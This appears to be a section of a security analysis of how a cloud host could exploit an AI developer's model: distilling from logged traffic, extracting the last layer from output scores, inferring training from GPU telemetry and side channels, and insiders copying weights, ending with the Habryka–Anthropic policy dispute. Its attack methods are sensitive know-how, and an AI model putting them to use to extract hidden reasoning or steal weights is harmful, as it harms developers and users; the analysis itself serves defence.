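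A stronger teacher can make a student model worse. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) trained copies of one student with different teachers and tested them on 172 programming problems. The best teacher was a version of the student that had improved through further training. It raised the student's average score from 7.10 to 13.55 out of 100, while two stronger teachers each lowered it to below 4. In competition mathematics, the student with this kind of teacher finished seven percentage points ahead of one taught by a stronger model.

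*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) predicts that, of two teachers with the same score, the larger will produce the worse student. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) found that the amount of data also matters. In a classification task with 90% of the training data removed, students of a smaller, less accurate teacher scored 15.56 percentage points higher than students of a larger one.

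The most capable model in a host's logs isn't necessarily the best teacher for the host's own model. The large cloud companies can reduce this problem by training large student models, which a small laboratory can't afford to do.

Choosing the data well can matter more than having a lot of it. *BRIDGE* (2025) is a method that passes knowledge through a model of intermediate size. In a test on medical questions, it scored 30.33% with 5% of the data, while the standard approach scored 27.02% with all of it.

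It also helps a distiller to be able to ask the teacher for another answer when the first is poor. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) used 5,231 prompts and allowed up to four times as many queries. The student's accuracy rose with the number of queries, but less when the teacher's defences distorted its answers more strongly. A distiller working only from logs normally has just the answer the customer got, good or bad.

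### The value of hidden reasoning

A final answer may be a single number, but the reasoning behind it can run to thousands of tokens, from which a student model can learn how to reach the answer. According to *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on training language models, once developers began to hide this reasoning, people who wanted it tried harder to trick closed models into revealing it, or turned to open models, whose weights let anyone generate it in full.

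A host that runs the serving software for a closed model is closer to the second position, because the model's reasoning passes through its machines even if the customer never sees it. OpenAI has made it much harder for customers to extract reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the success rate in an internal test fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. But software on the same machine could still record the reasoning, since those defences only stop the model from disclosing it to the user.

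Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much the exact reasoning is worth. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) argued that protecting that reasoning matters for safety in cybersecurity. According to O'Shei's summary, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those given the exact reasoning outperformed those given only high-level summaries. The advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts at problems more likely.

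In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used a weak model to write approximate reasoning from the summaries and final answers that closed models return. In a test with an open teacher, a student trained on these reconstructions initially did worse than one trained on the original reasoning, but the gap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The researchers found similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

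The proposed explanation is that distillation makes a student model more likely to find a correct solution at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes it succeed more reliably on the first attempt. The reasoning used for distillation therefore only has to be good enough for the student to sometimes find a correct solution.

The two findings are compatible. Javaheri and colleagues expanded the summaries into full reasoning before training on it, whereas OpenAI's students seem to have learned from the summaries directly. OpenAI also used only light reinforcement learning, and on different tasks. Javaheri and colleagues tested mathematics and students of at most 3 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for a large coding model. Still, a developer can't assume that a log is harmless just because it contains summaries instead of the original reasoning.

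Altering the teacher's text is not a promising defence either. Javaheri and colleagues tested a method that changes a model's outputs to make them worse training data. When the changes cut the teacher's performance by 10% or 30%, the student also did worse at first, but reinforcement learning removed almost all of the damage. Changes that cut the teacher's performance by 86% had a lasting effect on the student, but no customer would want to use a model that degraded.

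The need for reinforcement learning also limits how much of a model can be rebuilt from its logs. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large gains in ability come from reinforcement learning. Lambert agrees and thinks distillation is becoming less important as companies spend more on the later stages of training. On this view, a company that copied a million good answers would still have most of the work left to do.

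Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the gains from distillation as uneven, and says they can be massive for a particular skill if a company has no full training process for it. Google has strong models and a mature training process, so it would probably gain less from a tenant's logs than a host whose models lag well behind. But any host that already trains large models could do the reinforcement learning that makes imperfect data useful.

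### What a host's log would contain

Suppose that a host handles 10 million requests a day for one developer's model and stores them all. The figure is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. At that rate:

- 800,000 exchanges, as many as the samples DeepSeek used to distill R1, would pass through in just under two hours.
- 16 million exchanges, the total that Anthropic attributed to the three Chinese companies, would take 1.6 days.
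- A 30-day log would hold 300 million exchanges, almost 19 times that total.

If an average exchange had 1,000 tokens, the host would collect 10 billion tokens a day, more than twice what Epoch AI says is enough to distill R1. The host would need 15 to 40 days to match Lambert's estimate of the tokens in the campaigns against Claude, because the distillers' exchanges were much longer.

The size of a log is a poor guide to how much a student model can learn from it, though, because ordinary traffic is repetitive. A customer-service program may send the same instructions with every request, and many people ask for similar emails, summaries and translations. Once the student can predict such answers with near certainty, its cross-entropy loss on them is close to zero, and it learns almost nothing from seeing more of them.

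Customers also don't choose their questions to train the student model. A company that wants to improve its model at chemistry, for example, would write thousands of chemistry problems just beyond the model's current ability. A host can search its log for requests that its own model handles badly, but it can't fill the gaps if few customers ask about chemistry. The host also usually doesn't know whether the teacher model's answer was right. Coding sessions are a partial exception, because they often include test results that show whether the program worked.

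If half of the 10 million daily requests were near-duplicates, and 2% of the rest contained difficult problems that the student couldn't already solve, 100,000 useful requests would remain each day. Lambert says distillation datasets have typically had on the order of a million prompts. At 100,000 a day, the host would collect that many in ten days. Both percentages are invented, and the true ones could be much lower. But even if only one request in a thousand were useful, the host would reach a million in 100 days, provided it could keep the requests it selected.

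Real prompts are valuable even without the developer's answers. Lambert says that good prompts are now often the hardest part of a dataset to obtain, and a host's log contains millions from people doing real tasks. A host could in principle discard the answers and use another model as the teacher. Reinforcement learning would often also require the customer's code and a way to test the result, for example, and a log may contain only fragments of these.

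The logs may also omit the model's reasoning. A log of only questions and final answers is useful for teaching a student model style, format and simple tasks, but much less useful for teaching it to solve hard problems. If the log includes summaries of the reasoning, the host could try to reconstruct the full reasoning from them, as Javaheri and colleagues did. If it includes the full reasoning, the host has better training material than most of the companies accused of distilling Claude could get.

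The contents of a log matter more than its size. Thirty days of coding sessions that include the model's full reasoning could be a serious leak, while several years of short customer-service replies might be of very little use to a competitor.

### Draft models trained on live traffic

Some hosts already train small models on a larger model's traffic for the legitimate purpose of making the larger model faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This is faster because the hardware reads the large model's parameters from memory once for each set of predicted tokens instead of once for each token.

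The method doesn't change the quality of the answers. If the draft model gives a token the probability p_D and the large model gives it p_T, the software accepts the guess with this probability:

min(1, p_T / p_D)

When the large model rejects a guess, it draws a replacement from a corrected set of probabilities. The final text then has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

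The speed depends on how often the guesses are right. If the software accepts each guess with probability α, and the draft model makes k guesses at a time, each pass of the large model produces this many tokens on average:

(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

When the draft model guesses four tokens at a time, each pass of the large model produces about 2.3 tokens at an acceptance rate of 60% and about 3.4 at 80%. A host can therefore serve more customers with the same chips if it trains the draft model to imitate the large one more closely. Recent traffic is good training data for this because it resembles future requests. In October 2025, Together AI, a cloud company that mainly serves open models, announced a system that adapts its draft model to live traffic.

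Training a draft model on a large model's outputs is distillation, but it transfers little of the large model's ability. The draft model only guesses a few tokens ahead, and many of those are easy, such as the end of a common phrase or a closing bracket in a program. The large model replaces any wrong guesses. Some draft models also use the large model's internal calculations as input, so they can't work without the large model.

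The process still produces data that a passive log lacks. To check a guess, the large model calculates its own probabilities for the tokens the draft model proposed, much as a teacher does in on-policy distillation. The software normally discards these scores after use, but a host that trains its draft model continuously has a reason to keep some of them. Training a competing model would take a much larger student, far more computing power and longer student outputs for the teacher to score, but the host would already be running software that collects a teacher's scores and uses them to train a student.

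## What do output probabilities and machine telemetry reveal?

A model's output scores can reveal one of its main internal dimensions and much of the information in its last layer. Telemetry gives less precise information, such as whether a tenant is training or running a model, how large the model could be, and roughly how much computation went into it. None of this would let a competitor run the model, but it could help them plan their own. The know-how behind a model may leak more simply, through contact between engineers.

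### How scores expose the last layer

Before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The length of that list, d, is the model's width. The last layer is a table of numbers, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns. The model multiplies the two to get its logits, z:

z = W h

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 produces 100,000 scores at each step, but they all depend on only 4,096 numbers. The resulting pattern in the scores reveals the width.

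A toy model with five tokens and a width of two shows how. The table gives its scores for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

An observer who sees only the scores, and not W or any hidden state, can conclude that the width is two. For every token, the score for prompt 3 is twice the score for prompt 1 plus the score for prompt 2. The scores for any fourth prompt would also be a weighted sum of the first two columns.

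In a real model, any collection of more than d score vectors is linearly dependent, meaning at least one is a weighted sum of the others. Rounding errors make this slightly inexact, so researchers use singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data. The contributions drop sharply after the d-th direction.

The scores also reveal W, with one ambiguity. The columns for prompts 1 and 2 together equal W multiplied by a two-by-two table of hidden states, which the observer doesn't know. For any invertible table G,

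(W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h

so W and W G can produce exactly the same scores. The observer can recover W only up to a linear transformation.

### The 2024 attacks and what changed

In March 2024, two research groups showed that ordinary customers could reconstruct the full score vectors of commercial models. They could do this by combining two features that interfaces offered at the time. Interfaces returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and they let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose.

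In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that the researchers' estimates of all five models' widths were correct, but asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
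| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of the width of a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their measurements pointed to 4,600 to 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty data could only push the measurement up. Most known models of that width had about 7 billion parameters, so the researchers guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about as many for each token.

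OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to Carlini and colleagues. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now reveal only the log-probability of the token the model picked and no longer let customers adjust scores.

Ellis and colleagues found that even single log-probabilities, combined with the time a model takes to start answering, leak information about its size and shape. They tested the method on 32 open models. Their estimates of width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth (the number of layers) and total size were off by up to about 53% on average.

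However, the restrictions have made the attack far more expensive. Ellis and colleagues needed more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, which would cost over $2 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. In 2024, a more accurate answer cost between $1 and $800.

The last layer is of limited use to a competitor. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, it contains about 410 million numbers, a small part of a large model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the other layers. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model.

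### Why interface limits don't bind a host

A host that runs the serving software can record every score, so limits on a public interface don't affect it. For a model with a width of 16,384, the host would need slightly more than 16,384 score vectors. The model produces one vector for every token it writes, so about 33 answers of 500 tokens each would be enough. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per score, these vectors would take up 3.3 gigabytes.

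But a host in this position usually also has the weights in its machines' memory, and copying W from there would be simpler and exact. Extraction from scores matters more when someone can see the scores but not the weights. For example, an engineer who debugs the serving software might be allowed to read recorded scores but not open the weight files. A developer that restricts access to its weights therefore has a reason to restrict stored scores too.

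A host could also use recorded scores to detect when and how a developer updates its model. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a full retraining changes the set of score vectors a model can produce. If the scores change but still fall within the old set, the developer has probably changed only part of the model or its hidden instructions.

On a rented cluster, where the developer runs the serving software, the host must ordinarily rely on telemetry.

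### Memory and model size

Memory use sets an upper limit on a model's size:

number of parameters ≤ memory in use / bytes per parameter

If one copy of a model fills eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, the model can't have more than about 1.1 trillion parameters at one byte per parameter. At half a byte, which saves memory but reduces precision, the limit is about 2.3 trillion.

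The host has to guess how many bytes the developer uses per parameter and work out how many GPUs share one copy of the model, perhaps from the traffic between them. The model's true size could be well below the limit implied by memory use, because the key-value cache needs memory too and serving software often reserves most of the spare memory for it in advance. A reading taken while the weights are loading would be more informative than a later one.

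### Chip-hours and training compute

A host can estimate the computation used for training from how many chips a tenant used and for how long:

C = N × t × R × u

N is the number of chips, t the time in seconds, R the most operations a chip can do per second, and u the utilisation, the share of that maximum the chips actually achieve. For 100,000 chips that run for 90 days at 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation:

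100,000 × 7.8 million × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

For comparison, a US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

The host knows the number of chips, their type and the rental dates from its own records. It has to guess three other things:

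- Utilisation. At 25% the total would be 1.9 × 10^26, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10^26.
- The number format. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which would double R.
- How much of the cluster worked on the final model. Developers also use chips for experiments, and some training runs fail.

If only half the chips worked on the final model, at 25% utilisation, the total would be about 1 × 10^26. If all of them worked on it, at 50% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers, the total would be almost 8 × 10^26. Power readings could narrow this eightfold range, since busy chips draw more power. But a developer may split its training between several hosts, and each host would then see only part of the total.

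The host can combine this estimate with its estimate of the model's size to work out roughly how many tokens the model was trained on. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. If a model used a trillion parameters for each token and its training took 3 × 10^26 operations, it would have trained on about 50 trillion tokens. The rule applies to pretraining, so this figure would be too high if the developer spent much of the computation on reinforcement learning.

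A rival could use such numbers to decide how many chips to order, or to guess when the next model will come out. It would learn little from them about how to build that model. The FTC's staff did not report that any host had estimated a tenant's training compute this way.

### Telling training from inference

Most recent work on recognising what a GPU is doing comes from researchers who want to verify agreements on AI, because an inspector would need to know whether a data centre was secretly training a model. A cloud host could take many of the same measurements of its tenants.

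Training involves steps that inference doesn't. After the model processes some text, the software works backwards through the layers to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, then updates the parameters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the update makes training especially easy to recognise because it causes a brief dip in the GPU's power use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else.

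Training on a large cluster also makes power use rise and fall about once a second, because the GPUs use less power while they exchange results than while they calculate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this pattern in the power use of a whole facility.

| Study | Measurement | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine standard GPU readings, once a second | Nine types of GPU, up to eight at a time | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work |
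| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on the GPU's power supply | One H200, 17 open models | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | Current probe on the GPU's power supply | One H200, one model with 168 million parameters | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power meter for the whole facility | Simulated data only | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with 1% false alarms |

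These methods require different kinds of access. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud company controls the operating system and can read the GPU's own sensors. If the developer controls the cluster's software, the host may be unable to read those sensors, but it still has its power meters. A current probe requires physical access to the machine, which a host has.

Developers can disguise training, but doing so is expensive. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's method fell to 43% against the most difficult disguise. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A developer that pays over a billion dollars a month for computing power probably wouldn't accept such a slowdown just to hide its plans from its host.

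SpaceX, for example, could probably tell from power readings whether Anthropic was training models on Colossus or only running them. That would be commercially interesting, but it wouldn't reveal how Anthropic trains. The rhythm of the readings contains a little more information, because it depends on the size of the model, the amount of text in each step, how the developer divides the work between chips, and the hardware and network. The host knows its own hardware and network, but it couldn't work out the other three factors from this one measurement, though it might notice when the developer changed one of them.

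*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses timing and memory tests to show that a GPU is busy when the inspector trusts neither the GPU nor the machine that contains it. A host rarely faces this more difficult case, since it owns the hardware and can install its own meters.

### Recovering a model's design

Researchers have recovered much more detail from single GPUs. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) shows that a GPU's magnetic signal can reveal the structure of the network it is running, though the sensor had to be very close to the GPU's power cable.

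Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), inferred a model's architecture from the GPU's radio signals, using an antenna up to six metres away. They identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy, and settings such as the size of each layer with 94.0% accuracy. The method worked through a wall and needed no access to the victim's software.

However, they tested five consumer GPUs. In a data centre, thousands of GPUs transmit similar signals at once, and a large model is spread over many of them. A host could place its sensors much closer than an outsider, but it would still have to separate these signals and piece together the parts of the model. The structure of a large language model would also reveal less than that of the varied networks in these experiments, since language models mostly repeat similar layers. Much of what makes one language model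 better than another comes from its data and training methods.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) went further and recovered parameters, but from a network with only two layers of 32 filters each. The network ran on a small Nvidia board, with a probe placed next to the exposed chip. The researchers also detected signals from a language model on a consumer GPU from a metre away, through glass, but their work on extracting its parameters at that distance was only exploratory. These results don't suggest that a host could recover a trillion parameters this way.

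Timing the traffic on a machine's internal and network connections reveals less. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in GPU memory, describes such attacks as much weaker than those that recover weights, because they expose only coarse properties such as a model's size or architecture.

### Leaks about users

Several side-channel results reveal users' text rather than information about the model. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many small subnetworks, called experts, for each token. They reconstructed 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages using a record of which experts the model had activated. They tested one open model and assumed that the attacker already had a complete record.

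Nuriyev and Kulp name a malicious host as one possible attacker. A host that runs the serving software can already read the text, so their finding matters most if the host deletes the text but keeps the expert records, treating them as harmless telemetry. The host would then still have something close to a log of the conversations, which it could use for distillation. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting these records as carefully as the text.

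Other attacks recover less information or need a different setting. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), a program on one GPU estimated the length of answers generated by a model on another GPU. Its estimates had a correlation with the true lengths of 0.99 in favourable conditions and 0.71 to 0.80 with more varied requests. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes how to reconstruct a locally run model's prompts and answers from the computer's cache activity. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) also targets text processed by models on local devices, and cites earlier work that inferred a prompt's topic from the size and timing of encrypted network packets.

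These attacks threaten customers' privacy, but a competitor could learn almost nothing about how a model works from a length or a topic. Someone could in principle train an imitation on recovered answers, though a host would have easier ways to collect them.

### Know-how and the people who carry it

A developer's most useful secrets may be ideas that fit in a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines how to protect techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

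Weights are a large file that a developer can keep on a few well-guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. It can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The RAND researchers list 44 ways an attacker could obtain it, including through suppliers with access to information. The 20 experts they consulted were most concerned about people, such as employees who reveal too much in casual conversation or at conferences.

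A host is a supplier with unusually close access. Several of its staff may learn about a tenant's methods in the course of their jobs:

- Support engineers who investigate a failed training run may see error messages and configuration files, which can show how the developer divides its model between chips.
- Chip specialists who help a model run faster need to know which calculations it does and in what number format. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, so a developer that uses them has a strong reason to ask for this help.
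- Planners need to know how many chips the developer wants and when, which hints at the size and date of its next model.

Engineers who join a partner's team, as the FTC's staff described, could learn more than any of them.

Know-how doesn't always leak more easily than weights. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is difficult to memorise or explain, and one trick learned from it may not work without the rest. Stolen weights can also be used immediately, while a stolen technique takes chips, data and engineers to apply. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a good technique can improve every model its new owner builds. Large hosts that develop their own models have the resources to apply one, so a short, general idea could be both easier for them to obtain than a rival's weights and more valuable.

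The RAND researchers base much of this on expert judgement, and they don't measure how often know-how leaks from developers to hosts. Their main remedy is to divide information so that few people know all of it, which is hard to reconcile with technical support. A developer could give the host's engineers a test program that does the same calculations as its model but contains none of its real code or weights. But if the secret is an unusual way of arranging those calculations, the test program would reveal it.

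## Who at a host could copy the weights?

Copying the weights would give a host a developer's whole model at once, without having to train an imitation on logs or guess at the design from power readings. Few employees at a large cloud company could do this alone, because different teams usually manage the machines, the encryption keys and the security alarms. An executive who could direct all those teams would face much weaker barriers. There is no public evidence that a large host has ever copied a developer's weights, and people who have debated the risk disagree on whether one could and whether one would want to.

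### Where the weights are readable

Encryption protects stored weights only until a server loads the model. The server then decrypts them in its main memory and passes them to the GPUs, where they stay readable while the model runs, unless the machine uses confidential computing. To copy the weights from the GPUs, a thief would need the contents of every GPU that holds part of the model.

The serving software loads the weights often, because it starts the model on more machines when demand rises, and each new group of GPUs needs a full copy. If one copy took 64 GPUs, the roughly 325,000 GPUs that Anthropic rents from SpaceX could hold about 5,000 readable copies.

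RAND (2024), in a report on protecting weights from theft, warns that backups, leftover training checkpoints and researchers' own copies can be less secure than the main copy. It also mentions companies that threw away hard drives without properly erasing them, which matters for a host that constantly replaces disks. But the host isn't always the weakest point. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that researchers at developers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

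### Which roles could reach them

| Role at the host | What the role gives access to | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of a managed model service | The software that loads and runs the model | Approval rules and access logs |
| Administrators of the underlying machines | The layer of software beneath the tenant's own | Designs that give staff no way to log in to a tenant's memory |
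| Staff who manage encryption keys | Keys, or the rules for using them | No access to the weight files |
| Hardware technicians | Machines, cables and disks | No passwords or keys; guards and cameras |
| Security staff | Access logs, alarms and camera recordings | No access to the weights, though they could hide someone else's copying |
| Executives | Usually nothing directly | They would have to give orders to people in the other roles |

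On a rented cluster, the developer's own staff normally run the model, so the first role doesn't exist at the host.

These barriers work best against one person acting alone. A technician who can remove a disk doesn't have the keys to decrypt it, and the people who manage the keys don't have the encrypted file. Anthropic (2026) lists similar controls for its own staff in a plan from October 2024. Under the plan, nobody would have permanent high-level access to the weights, and anyone who needed temporary access would have to justify it and get a colleague's approval.

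An order from a senior executive could defeat such arrangements, because the people who are meant to check each other would be working together. The order would also create more witnesses, any of whom could report the theft.

A thief must also be able to run the model. According to RAND, this takes only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. A criminal group might struggle to find enough chips, but a large host already owns them. If the host runs a managed model service, it has the serving code too.

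### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy a model over a network is

t = 8 × P × b / r

where P is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter and r the speed of the connection in bits per second. (The 8 converts bytes to bits.) A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte.

| Connection speed | One trillion parameters | Three trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
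| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.8 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 278 days |

Connections inside an AI data centre commonly run at 100 gigabits a second or more, so an internal copy could be complete before anyone looked at an alarm. At one megabit a second, the copy would take three months, during which the thief would have to avoid notice and the developer might release a better model. Developers therefore limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold their weights, as Anthropic did when it strengthened its security in May 2025. Such limits do less to stop a host's own staff, who might be able to copy the weights to another machine in the same building or carry them out on a disk.

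### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the attackers a system could probably withstand. The table shows some of each level's requirements about insiders and suppliers. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Insiders | Suppliers and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
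| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls and training | Rely on the cloud provider's physical security; check that software is reputable |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Not part of the threat | Review suppliers' security; guard data centres and log visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider-threat programme; stricter control of access to the weights | Suppliers' security must match the developer's own |
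| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Occasional integrity tests for employees | Audit the hardware's code; use confidential computing; log all physical access |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone | Use only hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

At SL1, the cloud company helps protect the weights, and a small developer's weights are probably safer in a professional data centre than in its own office. By SL3, the developer also has to treat the cloud company as a possible threat. SL3 covers industrial spies and requires suppliers to be as secure as the developer, so a developer can't fully reach SL3 on a host's machines unless the host has reached it too.

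SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Some of the experts insisted on reducing the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. To make the choice easier, RAND suggests having authorised people work through software that lets them use the weights but makes copying difficult.

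At SL4, a developer should also vet its investors and anyone else in a position of influence. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and host its models, so each could pressure it in more than one way.

This scale ranks attackers mainly by their resources, so a host is difficult to place on it. An espionage team at a cloud company, if one existed, might have no more money or skill than a criminal group, but it would start with authorized access to the data center.

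RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that aims to make it possible, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The companies don't publish their security levels, and her estimate is now a year and a half old. If it was right, many developers had not yet fully dealt with the risk from insiders at their own offices, let alone at their hosts.

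### The dispute over Anthropic's policy

In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force, Anthropic promised that models needing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards would be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal their weights. The attackers it listed included criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and its own employees.

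Habryka's argument went roughly as follows:

1. A developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them.
2. Claude's weights were in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host them too.
3. With a senior executive's support, an espionage team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
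4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights, because the machines have to decrypt them to run the model.
5. Anthropic's list included corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those of its hosts.

He did not consider Anthropic's use of these hosts especially reckless. His complaint was that the company had promised something it probably couldn't deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied to all the company's deployments, including those in the cloud. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners. In a later message to Habryka, he pointed to a May 2025 change that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard covers.

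Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

It matters which of these defences applied to a host's staff, because Anthropic had to be able to stop them from taking the weights only if the policy covered them. If the policy excluded them, Anthropic could keep its promise even if they could take the weights.

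Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Habryka had assumed that "insider" meant someone who worked for Anthropic. He estimated that including the hosts' staff would raise the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky thought the word could naturally cover anyone with authorised access, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He didn't believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

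Habryka answered that the definition concerned access to systems. A data centre manager can have access to a machine without permission to access the weights on it. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and had not been able to find out why Anthropic had worded the definition differently.

On that reading, Anthropic's promise did cover a technician who could reach the machines but had no permission to access the weights. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said he didn't know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka remained doubtful.

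Another participant pointed out that AWS had designed its Nitro servers so that even its most privileged staff could not access customers' data, and that the security company NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting past such protections. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic itself listed improvements that data centres would need.

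Another participant objected that Habryka hadn't shown why the controls Anthropic used were inadequate. But Anthropic understandably keeps most of those controls secret, so neither Habryka nor his critics could test them.

Habryka had the better argument about the policy's wording. When Anthropic explained the May 2025 change, it referred to the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model. That phrase describes Anthropic's own staff more naturally than the staff of three of the world's largest companies. It is still unresolved whether a host could have taken the weights.

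Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also helps explain the disagreement. At ASL-3 it was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model that could help them make weapons, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the model's safeguards than through theft. That is a reasonable way to rank catastrophic risks, but it doesn't address a competitor that wants the model for itself. Such a competitor could do Anthropic great commercial harm without causing the kind of disaster the policy was written to prevent.

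### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. It now presents stronger security, roughly equal to RAND's SL4, as an industry-wide recommendation for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, or that could greatly accelerate important research.

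For models that accelerate research, Anthropic also recommends that developers protect against insiders with the highest levels of access, including their own chief executives. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has weakened its commitment to future protections without lowering its existing ones. The earlier policy treated security against state hackers as something Anthropic would eventually have to achieve itself.

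Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. The new policy no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand, which avoids the old argument. It also doesn't specify whether a host's staff count as insiders.

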